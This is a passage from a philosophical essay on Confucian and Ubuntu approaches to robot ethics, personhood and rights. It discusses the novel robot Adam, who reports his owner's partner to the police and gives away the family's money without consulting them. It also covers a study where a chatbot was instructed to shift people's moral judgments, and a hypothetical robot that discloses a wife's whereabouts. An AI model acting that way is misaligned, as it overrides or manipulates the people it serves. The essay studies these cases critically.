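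As in the second die-rolling study, people responded less to a robot than to a human. These results do not show whether role-based language would help, because both preachers gave the same sermon. Preaching is also an unusually hard role for a robot to fill, since a congregation may care whether the preacher believes the sermon.

According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a more recent study with an online panel in China measured whether people attributed moral emotions and agency to a chatbot after one brief conversation. It did not measure whether anybody behaved better. The participants were relatively young, urban and highly educated, so they do not represent people with a traditional Confucian upbringing well. There appears to be no comparable experiment on robot moral advice with participants from an African society, so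 the appeal of Ubuntu-based advice remains untested.

### When machines do change moral judgments

Moral advice from machines can influence people's judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice moved people's judgments about sacrificing one person to save five, whether or not the advice came with an argument.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that the right choice is unclear in the dilemma but clear in the die-rolling game. People who are unsure whether to sacrifice one person may welcome any answer, but a player who reports a two as a five already knows this is cheating, so a robot that points it out adds nothing. Viewers in the refusal study likewise responded best to explanations that gave them a fact they lacked. If this is right, robot advisers will have the most influence when people are uncertain, which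 is also when mistaken advice can do the most damage.

Conversation may also matter. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were and discussed them with a chatbot, and 47 took part in a follow-up. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a more lenient judgment when a person's rating was above the midpoint of the scale and a stricter one when it was below. The short conversations produced lasting shifts in people's judgments. Such exchanges resemble Confucian remonstrance more than a single sentence in a video does, but the chatbot was following instructions, not a view of its own about which judgments were correct. A robot with a list of roles could likewise push people toward whatever judgments the list's author wanted.

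## Duties of role and ritual in place of robot rights

A robot that reminds people of their duties raises the question of what they owe the robot. In 2016 the American company Boston Dynamics released a video of employees kicking its humanoid robot Atlas, hitting it with a hockey stick and pushing it with a heavy ball, which started a public argument about this question. Philosophers have mostly asked whether robots could have rights. In 2023 Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the philosopher Alan Strudler gave a Confucian answer. They accept that robots may have moral standing, but they want people to respect it by giving robots "rites" instead of rights.

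### From rights to rites

A rite, for Kim and Strudler, is a series of acts through which the participants recognize the value of what they are doing together and take a stance toward each other. This is their version of *li*, and it covers everyday conduct. In a handshake, one person holds out a hand and the other takes it, without either having to pull. Rites give every participant a part to perform, so whoever takes part has role obligations. The case for giving such obligations to robots has four premises:

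1. Rights are claims that separate parties hold against each other, so robot rights would make people and robots adversaries.
2. Role obligations come from a shared purpose, so they make people and robots a team.
3. Robots can take part in rites, or will be able to.
4. People and robots will do better as a team than as adversaries.

Kim and Strudler conclude that robots should have role obligations and no rights.

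Kim and Strudler first have to explain how a group can deal with wrongs without rights. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that people need rights to live with dignity. If Vik humiliates his colleague Matt, a bystander can say that Vik did wrong, but only Matt can say that Vik wronged *him*, which Feinberg explains by saying that Matt had a right. Kim and Strudler answer with an example from Craig Ihara. If a basketball player fails to pass to an unguarded teammate under the basket, everyone on the team can complain, not just that teammate, because the player has let the team down without violating anyone's right to the ball. Likewise, an engineer who recklessly endangers the robot Atlas during a rehearsal for disaster work has failed in the engineer's own role, even if Atlas had no right to safety.

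The team model works better for Atlas than for Matt. If all his colleagues enjoyed the joke, the team may have no complaint, so Matt needs a ground for objecting that doesn't depend on them. Atlas doesn't need one as long as nothing matters to it. The model seems adequate for today's robots mainly because nothing matters to them, and a Kantian could cite the same fact.

Kim and Strudler also draw on a passage in the *Analects* where Confucius calls Zigong a vessel. When Zigong asks what kind, Confucius says a jade one used in sacrifices. Kim and Strudler take the vessel to be sacred because of its part in the rite. On this view, a robot could earn respect through its role, regardless of what goes on inside it. But Confucius also says that the exemplary person is not a vessel, so his remark to Zigong is a qualified compliment at best.

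### Whether rights make enemies

Kim and Strudler's main example of the harm that rights can do is a marriage. One spouse asks the other to wash the dishes, and the other replies that they have a right not to. The reply hurts because it could just as well have been given to a stranger. Kim and Strudler fear that talk of robot rights would spoil cooperation with robots in the same way and could encourage people to expect a permanent war with machines.

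The example shows only that it is cold to invoke a right with someone close to you, not that having the right does any damage. Spouses have rights against assault and theft that most of them never mention, and those rights matter when affection has failed. Rights also don't create the conflicts they are used to settle. If robots ever had interests that conflicted with people's, denying robots rights would leave the conflict in place and remove one way of settling it.

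Rights can also express relational thinking. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle. In Māori legal thought, relationships carry built-in obligations, and the river's legal status recognized those obligations.

Kim and Strudler think the Confucian model suits only families, teams and similar groups, and that people should fall back on rights elsewhere. A delivery robot on a pavement mostly meets strangers, so the model leaves out much of robotics. Strudler's earlier *Confucian Skepticism about Workplace Rights* (2008) finds Confucian doubts about rights more formidable than liberals had recognized, but still tries to defend rights at work against them.

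Kim and Strudler's most troubling example also comes from the workplace. In their reading of the Confucians, authority belongs to whoever is competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved, so a robot can outrank people. They mention an Amazon warehouse where workers defer to a robot's directions about moving packages. In their view, the robot must use its authority properly, and the workers must follow that authority and object if it becomes illegitimate. But a worker whom the system drives too hard needs more protection than a chance to object, such as a legal right to rest breaks.

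Giving the obligation to the robot also draws attention away from the company that set its targets. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) similarly argues that the debate on robot rights favors uncertain future entities over people whom algorithms already harm, and replacing rights with rites doesn't answer that objection.

### Duties without claims

Current law gives AI systems neither rights nor duties. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that they are property and therefore never directly liable. But some lawyers have proposed an arrangement much like Kim and Strudler's. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines the idea of "legal actorship without legal personhood", under which the law would impose duties on AI agents without granting them entitlements.

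Human beings can have rights without having duties. Newborns are legal persons with rights, although, as *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) points out, they lack an adult's capacity to act in law. Maritime law does something like the reverse with ships, which claimants can sue and the authorities can arrest. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests this as a model for AI agents that have no identifiable owner. These precedents show that a court can treat a thing as legally bound, but the ship has not neglected any duty, and arresting it works because somebody wants it back.

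An agent can have obligations only if it can recognize a requirement and act on it, whereas a being can be wronged only if it has interests. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the usual distinction between moral agents, which have responsibilities, and moral patients, which have rights because harm to them matters. A machine could in principle be an agent without being a patient, so it could have obligations, provided it understood them, even if nobody could wrong it.

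Kim and Strudler admit that current robots lack the mental and emotional capacities for rites. They expect later robots to come close enough if functionalism is true, meaning that a mental state is whatever plays the right part in connecting stimuli, other mental states and behavior. For readers who think a mind also needs conscious experience, they point to Japanese respect for mountains, which people preserve for the mountains' own sake. That comparison supports respecting robots but not giving them duties, because people don't expect mountains to fulfill a role. Without functionalism or a similar theory, a robot's "role obligation" is a requirement that its makers have to meet.

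The arrangement would also become dangerous if robots acquired interests. Roman masters expected service from their slaves, who also lacked legal personhood. Slavery was monstrous because slaves were people whom their masters could wrong. Kim and Strudler's scheme is harmless only if nobody can wrong a robot, yet they start by allowing that robots may have moral standing. A robot that could suffer would need a claim against being harmed that held even when the rest of its team wanted it to suffer.

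### What people owe a robot teammate

Kim and Strudler argue that human teammates owe a robot mainly what their joint project requires, such as not exposing it to pointless danger. On this view, a researcher may kick the robot Atlas to test its balance but not for fun. Atlas exists to extend human abilities, so a useful kick fits its own "good life", which for now depends on human purposes. Kicking it for fun is wrong because it corrupts the person who does it. Kim and Strudler add that people make robots in their own image and degrade themselves by abusing them. In SwissCognitive's *A Confucian Perspective on Human-Robot Interactions* (2023), Kim says he thinks parents who let their children treat humanoid robots however they like would harm the children's education and "the relationship with the robots too".

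Apart from that last phrase, the reasons mostly concern human character. They resemble Kant's argument about animals. *The Kant-inspired indirect argument for non-sentient robot rights* (Flattery, 2023) explains that several technology ethicists have extended this argument to robots. In their version, people who mistreat humanlike machines may come to mistreat people, so they have a reason to treat such machines well even if the machines have no moral standing. Confucians can add that practising *li* shapes people even when it is directed at no one.

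Both arguments depend on the claim that abusing robots makes people worse, and Kim and Strudler offer no evidence for it. If the damage comes from habit, an engineer who kicks Atlas forty times a day to test its stability may be at greater risk of becoming a worse person than a visitor who kicks it once for fun. They could reply that kicking a robot to test it affects character differently from kicking it for fun. This is plausible, but it is also a psychological claim that would need testing.

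Little of *shu* remains in this relationship, since Atlas has no wishes to consider. Reciprocity here means that each side plays a matching part, as in a handshake.

### A household robot that defers by age and sex

Role-based robots could do more serious harm among the people they serve. Traditional Confucian society ranked ministers below rulers, wives below husbands and the young below their elders. Kathleen Higgins's worry about oppressive roles is more pressing when a machine enforces those roles.

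Imagine a household robot that its maker advertises as respectful of family tradition. It serves a grandfather, his son, the son's wife and their sixteen-year-old daughter. When requests conflict, it puts older generations before younger ones, and men before women of the same generation. In Wen and colleagues' format for role norms, one of its rules might be:

*Asks(Husband, Whereabouts(Wife)) ∧ Rel(Robot, Husband, Subordinate, Supervisor) ⇒ O Tell(Robot, Husband)*

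There is no matching rule for the wife. When she asks where her husband is, the robot replies that it is not its place to discuss him. If she asks it to keep her visit to a lawyer private, it still tells him if he asks. The robot is courteous throughout, and every answer follows from the roles. *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, 2023) gives a milder, existing example. A location-tracking app may appeal to someone who worries about a partner's safety, but it can also help that person control the partner.

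People have long enforced such ranks without robots, though less thoroughly. A housekeeper who sympathized with the wife might choose not to mention the lawyer. The robot would not make that exception, and its maker can ship the same ranking to a million homes, including some where the family had given it up. Letting the robot learn its norms at home would not help, because it would learn whatever ranking the family already had. The robot's manner also matters. Zhu, drawing on Kate Darling, includes voice and gender among the tools designers use to frame a robot, and a meek female voice may suggest to the daughter that women are supposed to serve.

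### When a hierarchy is just

The most developed Confucian reply comes from Daniel Bell and Wang Pei's book *Just Hierarchy* (2020). They reject hierarchies of race, sex and caste, but argue that large societies need some ranking, so the useful question is which rankings are justified. In Palladium's *The Case for Hierarchy* (2020), an essay drawn from the book, they call a hierarchy bad when it has become rigid and when it benefits only those in power and harms those at the bottom. What makes a hierarchy good depends on the kind of relationship involved.

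| Relation | What justifies the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Family members and other intimates | The roles shift over time |
| Rulers and citizens | The rulers serve the citizens |
| Strong and weak states | Both sides benefit |
| Humans and animals | Humans are not cruel |
| Humans and machines | The machines serve human purposes |

Rank by age can pass the test for families. Bell and Wang cite research suggesting that emotional intelligence grows with age, which gives elders some claim to the last word, and the young eventually become elders. The order may even reverse, as when a parent with Alzheimer's disease comes to depend on a child's decisions. A husband's rank over his wife fails the test because it never shifts. In the Center on National Security's interview *Just Hierarchies in China and as Model for Other Nations* (2020), Bell rejects permanent male dominance. He also says even young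 children have a duty to criticize parents who do wrong, provided they do it in the right way. Such remonstrance is thus part of what makes parental authority acceptable.

In a review of the book, Chen (2021) doubts that shifting roles are enough. Bell and Wang recommend that lovers take turns at being dominant, but Chen replies that if habits of domination are bad, taking turns may teach them to both partners. The objection also applies to families. If a woman is bullied by her mother-in-law for thirty years and then bullies her own son's wife, the roles have shifted but the bullying continues. Whether a hierarchy benefits the people at the bottom is therefore a better test of it than whether they will one day be at the top.

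Confucians also disagree about how much hierarchy they need. According to *Questions for Hierarchical Confucianism*, Sor-hoon Tan reconstructs a Confucian social order that is not inherently hierarchical, while others hold that early Confucians wanted unequal status as well as a division of labor. In *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Angle would start from care, reciprocity and growth, and thinks "humane" may be more accurate than "just". A division of labor is enough for a robot, which can put a nurse's instructions about medicine before a visitor's without ranking the nurse above the visitor in anything else.

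Bell and Wang are much harsher about machines than Kim and Strudler. They say machines should be our slaves, which seems to rule out the warehouse robot with authority over workers. Zhu takes two principles from their book: AI systems should be tools that rank below humans, and people should judge them by whether they help humans live up to their roles. Bell and Wang would support a machine that gives people more time to care for their parents, but would restrict a cute robot that the parents came to love more than their children. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, suggests making care robots ugly to limit attachment. This won't suit every job, because a robot that works with autistic children often has to seem somewhat human, as Zhu notes.

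The test of helping people live up to their roles doesn't protect the wife by itself, because her husband may think a good wife has nothing to hide. Zhu raises this kind of problem and, drawing on Bell's other work, answers that more fundamental moral principles must limit role duties. Bell and Wang's discussion of self-driving cars suggests one such limit. If owners could choose how politely their cars drove, considerate drivers would keep giving way to reckless ones until they lost patience, so Bell and Wang propose that every car defer by default. A household robot built on the same idea would protect the privacy of everyone's whereabouts equally.

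### What a design review can check

Before the household robot goes on sale, a reviewer who has its norms and a working unit to test can only partly check Bell and Wang's conditions.

| Condition | What the reviewer can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks can shift | Whether each ranking has an event that ends or reverses it | Whether the family will apply it fairly |
| Those lower down benefit | Whether the robot meets their requests in test cases | Whether their lives go better |
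| Juniors can remonstrate | Whether an objection reaches someone who can act on it | Whether that person will listen |
| Outside principles limit the roles | Whether the robot keeps to the limits at every rank | Whether they are the right limits |

A reviewer could expose the worst rules by repeating each request with the two people's places exchanged. For example, a husband asks about his wife, and then the wife asks about her husband. Any difference in the robot's answers needs a reason. Being the husband is not a good enough reason, because that rank never shifts. Being sixteen may justify a different answer to some requests, but only until the person grows up. This test uses the golden rule's exchange of places to find the inequalities that a Confucian designer has to defend.

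Ranks that can change are hard to check. If the grandfather has the last word until he can no longer make decisions, somebody has to declare that he can't. If his son can do this by tapping a screen, the son can take away his authority while he is still able to decide. If only a doctor can do it, the grandfather may go on giving dangerous orders for months. The reviewer can see which rule the designer chose, but not how the family will use it.

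Only the wife can report whether she benefits, and she may not be frank in front of her husband. The maker would have to interview family members separately after the robot had been in the home for a while, and be willing to withdraw the ranking if the answers were bad.

Remonstrance is easier to test, at least in part. The reviewer can give the robot wrongful orders from the grandfather and check whether it objects, then have the daughter contest one of the robot's decisions and see what happens to her complaint. Wen and colleagues' program would fail some of these tests because it never objects without being asked. A robot that records the daughter's complaint but changes nothing would also fail.

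The outside limits would protect the wife best. A norm against revealing any adult's whereabouts without consent applies at every rank, and a reviewer could test it quickly. It also effectively gives her a right. Kim and Strudler could accept such a norm because they deny rights only to robots, but they would then have to give up the idea that rights turn team members into adversaries.

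## Whether a robot can be a person under Ubuntu

Kim and Strudler want robots to have duties without rights, and leave open how much moral standing a robot has. Ubuntu suggests one way to decide. If human beings become persons by living well with others, a robot that lives well with others might become one too. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) argues that it could. Cindy Friedman also starts from Ubuntu but worries about the human beings, because she thinks nobody can become fully human by keeping company with a robot.

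### Klara and Adam

Jecker and Atuire use "person" for anything with high moral standing, which often includes a right to life. Something that isn't a person can still matter for its own sake, but to a lesser degree. They take their two main examples from novels.

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is a solar-powered "artificial friend" to Josie, a seriously ill girl. She is loyal to Josie, befriends Josie's boyfriend and grows close to her mother, who hopes Klara could take Josie's place if the girl died. Klara concludes that this would have failed, because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her. Jecker and Atuire apply the same idea to Klara, who could never be Josie but can be a person as Josie is, because of how she relates to others and how well she fills her role. Technical quality doesn't decide whether a robot is a person, and customers in the novel never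 took to the B3, a more advanced model.

In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, Adam is a brilliant reasoner who belongs to Charlie. He discovers that Charlie's girlfriend, Miranda, once lied in court to convict the man who had raped her best friend. The friend had killed herself. Adam reports Miranda to the authorities, which leads to a prison sentence and threatens the couple's plan to adopt a small boy. He also gives away the fortune he has earned for them. Charlie destroys him with a hammer, and the novel's Alan Turing later tells Charlie that Adam was sentient.

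| View | What makes something a person | Klara | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, as Jecker and Atuire read it | Communing with others, and prosocial virtues such as loyalty and generosity | Yes | No |
| Kantian | Sentience, rationality and moral reasoning | Unclear | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Sentience | Unclear | Yes |

Jecker and Atuire state the Ubuntu criteria inconsistently. They usually treat both communing and prosocial virtues as necessary, but at one point they accept incorporation into a community "and/or" a prosocial contribution. They can't mean "and/or", since they also say that a robot that joined its human friends in terrible crimes would not be a person, however well it fitted in. Their table of criteria also lists rationality as necessary under Ubuntu, although they argue that Klara could have been a person with far less intelligence if she had kept her social skills.

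The examples are also less clear-cut than they seem. Klara narrates her novel, so readers who come to see her as a person may be responding to her apparent inner life as much as to her friendships. Adam does have ties of a kind, since Charlie and Miranda later admit that they miss him and that he cared for them in his own way.

### Gordon's objections

John-Stewart Gordon's commentary, *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (2022), described this account as a step back. He objects to its criteria for personhood, but is inclined to grant moral and legal personhood to robots like those in the novels. He thinks such robots may exist only in the distant future. His new book "builds steadily toward a strong claim about robot rights", according to Seval's *John-Stewart Gordon (2026) The Robot Rights Manifesto* (2026). Jecker, Atuire and Ajei replied to the commentary in *Two Steps Forward*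 (2022).

Jecker and Atuire give intelligence moral weight only when it serves social life. Gordon's first objection is that a machine applies its intelligence to everything it does. Jecker and colleagues accept this but say it doesn't affect their claim. They are right, since a chess computer may be highly intelligent and nobody thinks it is a person. But they don't explain why more relevant reasoning, such as working out what is fair to a stranger, should count for so little.

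Gordon also disputes the meaning of "pro-social". He thinks that Adam acted well, because lying under oath is wrong, and that any framework that denies Adam personhood must be mistaken. Jecker and colleagues answer that Miranda lied out of loyalty to her friend and fear that the man would attack somebody else, whereas Adam knowingly brought his family to ruin, hurt an innocent child, and gave the family no chance to deliberate with him first. Their reply makes Miranda's case look stronger than it was by saying that the man killed her friend. In the original paper, the friend killed herself.

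The point about deliberation is the best part of the answer. A Confucian would also have expected Adam to remonstrate with Miranda before going to the police. But this objection concerns his method, and leaves open whether a robot that pleaded with Miranda for a month and then reported her would count as pro-social. A wider community also has an interest in honest testimony. Jecker and colleagues side with the family, as Confucius did over the stolen sheep, but they also exclude robots that collude in terrible crimes. They therefore need a standard for when loyalty has gone too far, which the term "pro-social" doesn't supply.

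### Saving a robot or a human being

The third objection concerns a rescuer who can save only one of Klara and Josie. Jecker and Atuire say that the rescuer, whether human or robot, should save Josie, other things being equal. They consider justifying this by the special tie among members of the human family, but reject the idea because robots could then favour other robots on the same grounds. They prefer to say that moral standing depends on how well a being relates to humans.

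They imagine Klara-Q+, a robot that relates to Josie better than any human could. By their own measure, she should rank at least as high as a human, but they rank her lower, arguing that people judge from a human standpoint. They allow exceptions only when other things are not equal, and would save either version of Klara before an unreformable Hitler or Slobodan Milošević.

They cite the PackBots that disarmed bombs for American troops in Iraq as evidence that people already think this way. Soldiers gave damaged robots medals, organized missions to retrieve them and held funerals for them, but still sent them into danger in place of human beings. This shows that people can feel real affection for a machine and still firmly prefer human beings, but it can't show that the preference would be right for a robot like Klara-Q+.

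Gordon argues that preferring the robot only over perpetrators of genocide is arbitrary, and that preferring the human when both score equally as persons is speciesist. Jecker and colleagues answer the charge of speciesism by saying that "we are human", and that this connects people to one another in morally significant ways. Aliens with no such connection might reasonably choose differently.

That is a respectable reason for a human rescuer, much like a parent's reason for saving their own child first. But it is very close to the family tie that the original paper rejected, and it has the same defect: Klara isn't human, so it gives her no reason to save Josie before another robot. A designer can still build robots that save people first, but would need another justification.

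On the first charge, they reply that the number of victims doesn't matter. People who commit genocide are not persons, they argue, and highly prosocial robots are. But it is hard to limit this exclusion to killers, because Adam killed nobody and still failed to qualify. A human who reported a relative to the police and gave the family's savings to charity would seem to fail in the same way. Jecker and Atuire say that such people never become mere objects, which is only partly reassuring.

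### Two senses of "person"

*Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (Wareham 2023), a chapter first published as an article in 2021, suggests a way to resolve this difficulty. Much as Gyekye did, Wareham separates two senses of "person". The "perfectionist" sense refers to moral excellence. Kenneth Kaunda, the president of Zambia, is said to have puzzled his guests by calling Margaret Thatcher "truly a person" in this sense, which he meant as high praise. The "threshold" sense refers to the minimum that gives a being full moral standing and the rights that go with it. Wareham knows of nobody who has proposed that people must be morally excellent to have those rights.

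Jecker and Atuire come close to proposing it. They hold that an individual's moral status rises and falls with the excellence of their relationships, and they attribute this view to Gyekye, though he insisted that human beings are persons from the start. Their conclusion about Adam would be much more plausible as a judgment of his character than of what others may do to him.

Wareham therefore uses a threshold test from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, which has two parts:

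- A *subject* of communal relationships can think of itself as part of a "we", work toward shared ends and care how others fare.
- An *object* of communal relationships is something that typical human beings could include in a "we", sympathize with, and help or harm.

Rocks can be neither subjects nor objects of communal relationships, many wild animals can only be objects, and full persons can be both. Wareham argues that an AI system could in principle be a full person. Being an object seems fairly easy, since people already treat robots as companions and audiences sympathize with fictional ones. Being a subject is harder because a machine might produce all the signs of sympathy without feeling any, an objection associated with the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block.

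Wareham replies that wrongly excluding a person is worse than wrongly including a thing, just as denying the equality of slaves was far worse than the ancient Egyptians' exaltation of cats. He adds that faking moral responses convincingly would take an impossible amount of storage, citing a calculation that an unthinking machine would need to store more items than there are particles in the universe to pass as human in conversation. That calculation applies to a machine that looks up every reply in a stored list. Chatbots based on language models generate their replies, so they can be convincing on ordinary hardware, and the calculation is now little evidence of whether they feel anything.

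The argument from caution is better, but wrongly counting a robot as a person can harm people when the robot competes with them for rescue, care or time. Appearances are also easy to manufacture. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Ladak and colleagues, with 1,163 participants, in which a physical body, prosocial behaviour, autonomous decisions and emotional expression drove how much moral consideration people thought an AI deserved. A company can design all four into a product, so a presumption based on appearances would give companies a good deal of control over which machines count as persons.

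### Friedman's argument

Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, asks what such a product does to its owner. She begins with Chuck, a Texan in the documentary *Hi, AI!* who tries to start a romance with a humanoid robot called Harmony. They drink coffee together, talk by a campfire and take a road trip. Friedman takes Ubuntu as her starting point without defending it, and her argument runs as follows:

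1. People become fully human, meaning morally good, through humane relations with other human beings.
2. Humane relations involve equality, reciprocity and solidarity.
3. Nobody can have these with a present-day humanoid robot.
4. So nobody becomes fully human through relations with such robots alone.
5. People have a moral duty to become fully human and limited time for relationships.
6. So robots that crowd out human relations are a moral concern.

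The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chuck and Harmony are not equals, because she lacks human capacities and he can buy and sell her. She can say that she loves him but can't return his feelings, so there is no reciprocity. Solidarity requires emotional investment in the other person, which she is also incapable of.

Friedman considers the objection that a robot might help people get on with each other. Kaspar, for example, is a robot that helps autistic children practise social interaction. Friedman accepts that this may help a child become more fully human, but she credits the human relationships that follow. Kaspar's developers have worried that some children might find the robot more comfortable than people and withdraw further.

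The demand for reciprocity is too strong as it stands. A mother in the last stage of dementia may no longer recognize the daughter who nurses her or be able to return her concern. Under an ethic like Ubuntu, the daughter would surely still become more fully human by caring for her. Friedman points out that human beings share organic features that enable them to develop the relevant capacities, but the mother has permanently lost hers.

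The mother still has a good of her own. She can be comfortable or in pain, and her daughter's care makes a difference to her. Harmony lacks even this, so Friedman could replace reciprocity with the weaker requirement that there be somebody to care about, and reach the same conclusion about today's robots.

The claim about crowding out is empirical, and it won't hold for everybody. A man who would otherwise spend the evening alone loses no human company by talking to a robot. Friedman herself cites research in a community of older adults where social robots got residents talking to each other and drew them into the shared space.

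### Whether playing the part is enough

The two sides disagree less about current robots than their conclusions suggest. Jecker and Atuire say that today's robots are not like Klara, and Friedman limits her argument to today's robots. They also address different questions, since Jecker and Atuire ask what people owe a robot and Friedman asks how robots affect people's characters.

Their real disagreement is about a hypothetical Klara who behaves exactly as she does in the novel but feels nothing. Friedman thinks Josie's affection for her would go unreturned, but Jecker and Atuire think she could still be a person. In support, they cite an argument that good care depends on expressive behaviour and the environment it creates, whatever the carer feels. They also point out that some African traditions recognize duties to ancestors, who are not sentient, and that many environmental philosophers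 value ecosystems. In a summary of their later book, Jecker and Atuire (2024) still say that consciousness is not necessary for personhood.

Neither comparison is enough to support Jecker and Atuire's argument. Ancestors once had feelings and wishes, and an ecosystem can matter without being anybody's friend. Together, the comparisons suggest that something without feelings may have some kind of moral standing, but Jecker and Atuire must show that it can have a person's standing because it is kind and loyal, which is a much stronger claim. Kindness normally includes caring about somebody. If the unfeeling Klara only does what a kind friend would do, it is doubtful that she has the virtue, and their criteria require virtues. Metz's test, as Wareham applies it, also requires a subject to have an emotional stake in how others fare.

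Friedman therefore has the better case about personhood, but Jecker and Atuire may well be right that a machine can provide useful care without feeling anything. Some writers worry even about such care. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports Aimee van Wynsberghe's argument that a robot that seems to reciprocate deceives people to gain their acceptance. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, argues that chatbots simulate social life without sharing in it and may accustom people to one-sided relationships. Naidoo considers it a mistake to treat AI itself as a bearer of Ubuntu.

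### Robots and people without ties

At the end of the novel, the manager of the shop that sold Klara finds her in a junkyard and tells her that she was one of the finest robots she ever had. Jecker and Atuire treat this as the end of a life well lived, but it also exposes a serious problem with their account. If Klara's standing comes from her ties to others, a family that stops caring about her removes part of the reason not to throw her away, so people owe a robot less when they treat it badly.

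Human beings could face the same problem. Wareham asks whether Metz's test would give less standing to people with severe deformities or very unpleasant manners, since others may find it harder to identify with them. If standing depended on actual relationships, it would also be hard to explain why a hermit or an abandoned baby has it.

In 2022, Jecker and Atuire replied that all human beings remain objects of moral concern, however they behave. For robots, they drew on the view of the Bulsa, a people of northern Ghana, that anything in a relationship with a human being deserves some respect. On this view, Charlie was wrong to smash Adam with a hammer, although people may reprogram or even destroy a dangerous robot in a more considered way. This protects Adam but not a robot that nobody has met. Jecker and Atuire also said that human communities should keep the final say over a robot's standing,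 so they accept the problem in the case of robots.

Their later book, *What Is a Person?* (2025), changes the theory. It holds that personhood emerges from social relations among human beings, and that all humans have it equally from birth to death and cannot lose it. In *Jecker and Atuire's African reflections on being a person*, Metz explains that personhood rests on a family-like tie that every living human has, whether or not anyone recognizes it. He finds three descriptions of this tie in the book: descent from other humans, sharing a human kind of life, and having mattered to someone.

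Metz notes that the three criteria are not equivalent. Descent protects the hermit and the abandoned baby but seems to exclude every robot, and sharing a human kind of life probably does the same. Having mattered to someone could include Klara, but it would exclude a robot that nobody had ever cared about, and possibly some newborns. The book therefore protects isolated people most securely through the criteria that depend least on actual relationships.

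Suppose a factory makes two identical robots, and one goes to a loving home while the other stays in a warehouse. Under the 2022 account, only the first can become a person. Wareham's test depends on what a being can do, so it gives both the same standing. The difference in personhood harms nobody if neither robot can feel anything, but if they can suffer, the one in the warehouse needs protection before anyone forms a relationship with it.

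So relationships shouldn't be the only basis for moral standing, and Jecker seems to have come to agree. *Universalism, Pluralism, and the Moral Status of Social Robots* (2024) describes her later view that several combinations of features can make something a person and that none of them is necessary. On this view, the robot in the warehouse could count as a person, but so might Adam, because he can reason. Others still put the relationship first. *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* (Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes continuity as the basis for moral status. If continuity means a lasting tie, it would support Klara's claim for as long as the family kept her.

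### Companion and care robots

Jecker and Atuire want designers to start from the community a robot will join, and to stop building robots mainly to predict and change people's behaviour for profit. They think a care robot should form ties with the particular people it looks after, and that its social skills matter more than its intelligence. They avoid the word "user" because Klara is more to Josie than an object she uses. It would also follow that a manufacturer needs a decent way to retire a robot that a family has come to love.

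Friedman doesn't oppose humanoid robots, but she wants designers to think carefully about where to use them and to make sure that people keep up their human relationships. Nyholm suggests warning systems that explain what a robot can and can't do, which would make people less likely to mistake simulated affection for real affection. Naidoo worries that if machines take over customer service and mental health support, poorer people may have to talk to machines while richer people still get a human being. Naidoo calls this "relational apartheid".

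The two approaches can lead to conflicting designs, for example for a companion robot for a widow who lives alone. A designer who wanted another Klara would have it remember her stories, share her jokes and become hard to part with. A designer who shared Friedman's concerns would have it suggest inviting the neighbours over and go quiet when her daughter rings. If the widow grew devoted to the robot and her daughter's calls got shorter, the first designer might consider the robot a success, but the second would consider it a failure.

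Friedman's advice is safer for robots now on sale, since neither side thinks these robots are persons. Jecker and Atuire also accept that social robots can damage human relationships, and they partly blame companies that design for profit. Segun (2024) similarly argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* that companies' motives for adopting AI may conflict with African ideas of community and dignity. To check whether a robot is damaging the widow's relationships, a company could count how often she sees or speaks to other people before it arrives and again six months later, and change the design if the number falls.

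## Thaddeus Metz's Ubuntu case against utility-maximizing machines

The threshold test that Wareham borrowed from Thaddeus Metz belongs to a larger theory of right and wrong. Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, wants a single principle that draws on Ubuntu and can compete with Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. In 2021 he used African values to argue that designers should not build machines to maximize utility, meaning the expected balance of well-being over suffering for everyone affected. He was arguing specifically against act-utilitarianism, which requires each act to maximize utility. He treats machines as tools, so he faults the people who built or deployed a machine for any wrong it does.

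### From producing harmony to respecting a capacity

In *The Motivation for "Toward an African Moral Theory"*, Metz complains that the Ubuntu maxim is too indeterminate to help a judge choose a sentence. In 2007 he therefore looked for a principle that would explain twelve moral judgments. Six are equally common in Africa and the West, including the judgment that killing innocent people for money is wrong. He considers the other six more common in Africa, including the judgments that politics should seek consensus and that people have some duty to marry and have children. He concluded, in wording that his critic Oyowe quotes, that "an action is right just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord", and wrong "to the extent that it fails to develop community".

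In a revised edition of the article, in Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), Metz defines harmony as a combination of two relationships:

- *Identity* means sharing a way of life. People think of themselves as a "we", the others in the group count them as members, and they coordinate their activities to reach common ends.
- *Solidarity* means acting for one another's good. People wish each other well, think each other worthy of help, and intend to help. They then do help, for the other person's sake, and they feel good or bad depending on how that person fares.

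Identity and solidarity can occur separately. Workers and managers may identify with the same firm without caring about each other, and an anonymous donor shows solidarity without identity. Metz thinks identity has little moral value by itself, because members of the party that enforced apartheid strongly identified with one another. He considers solidarity alone better, and the two together, which he compares to friendship or a broad kind of love, best.

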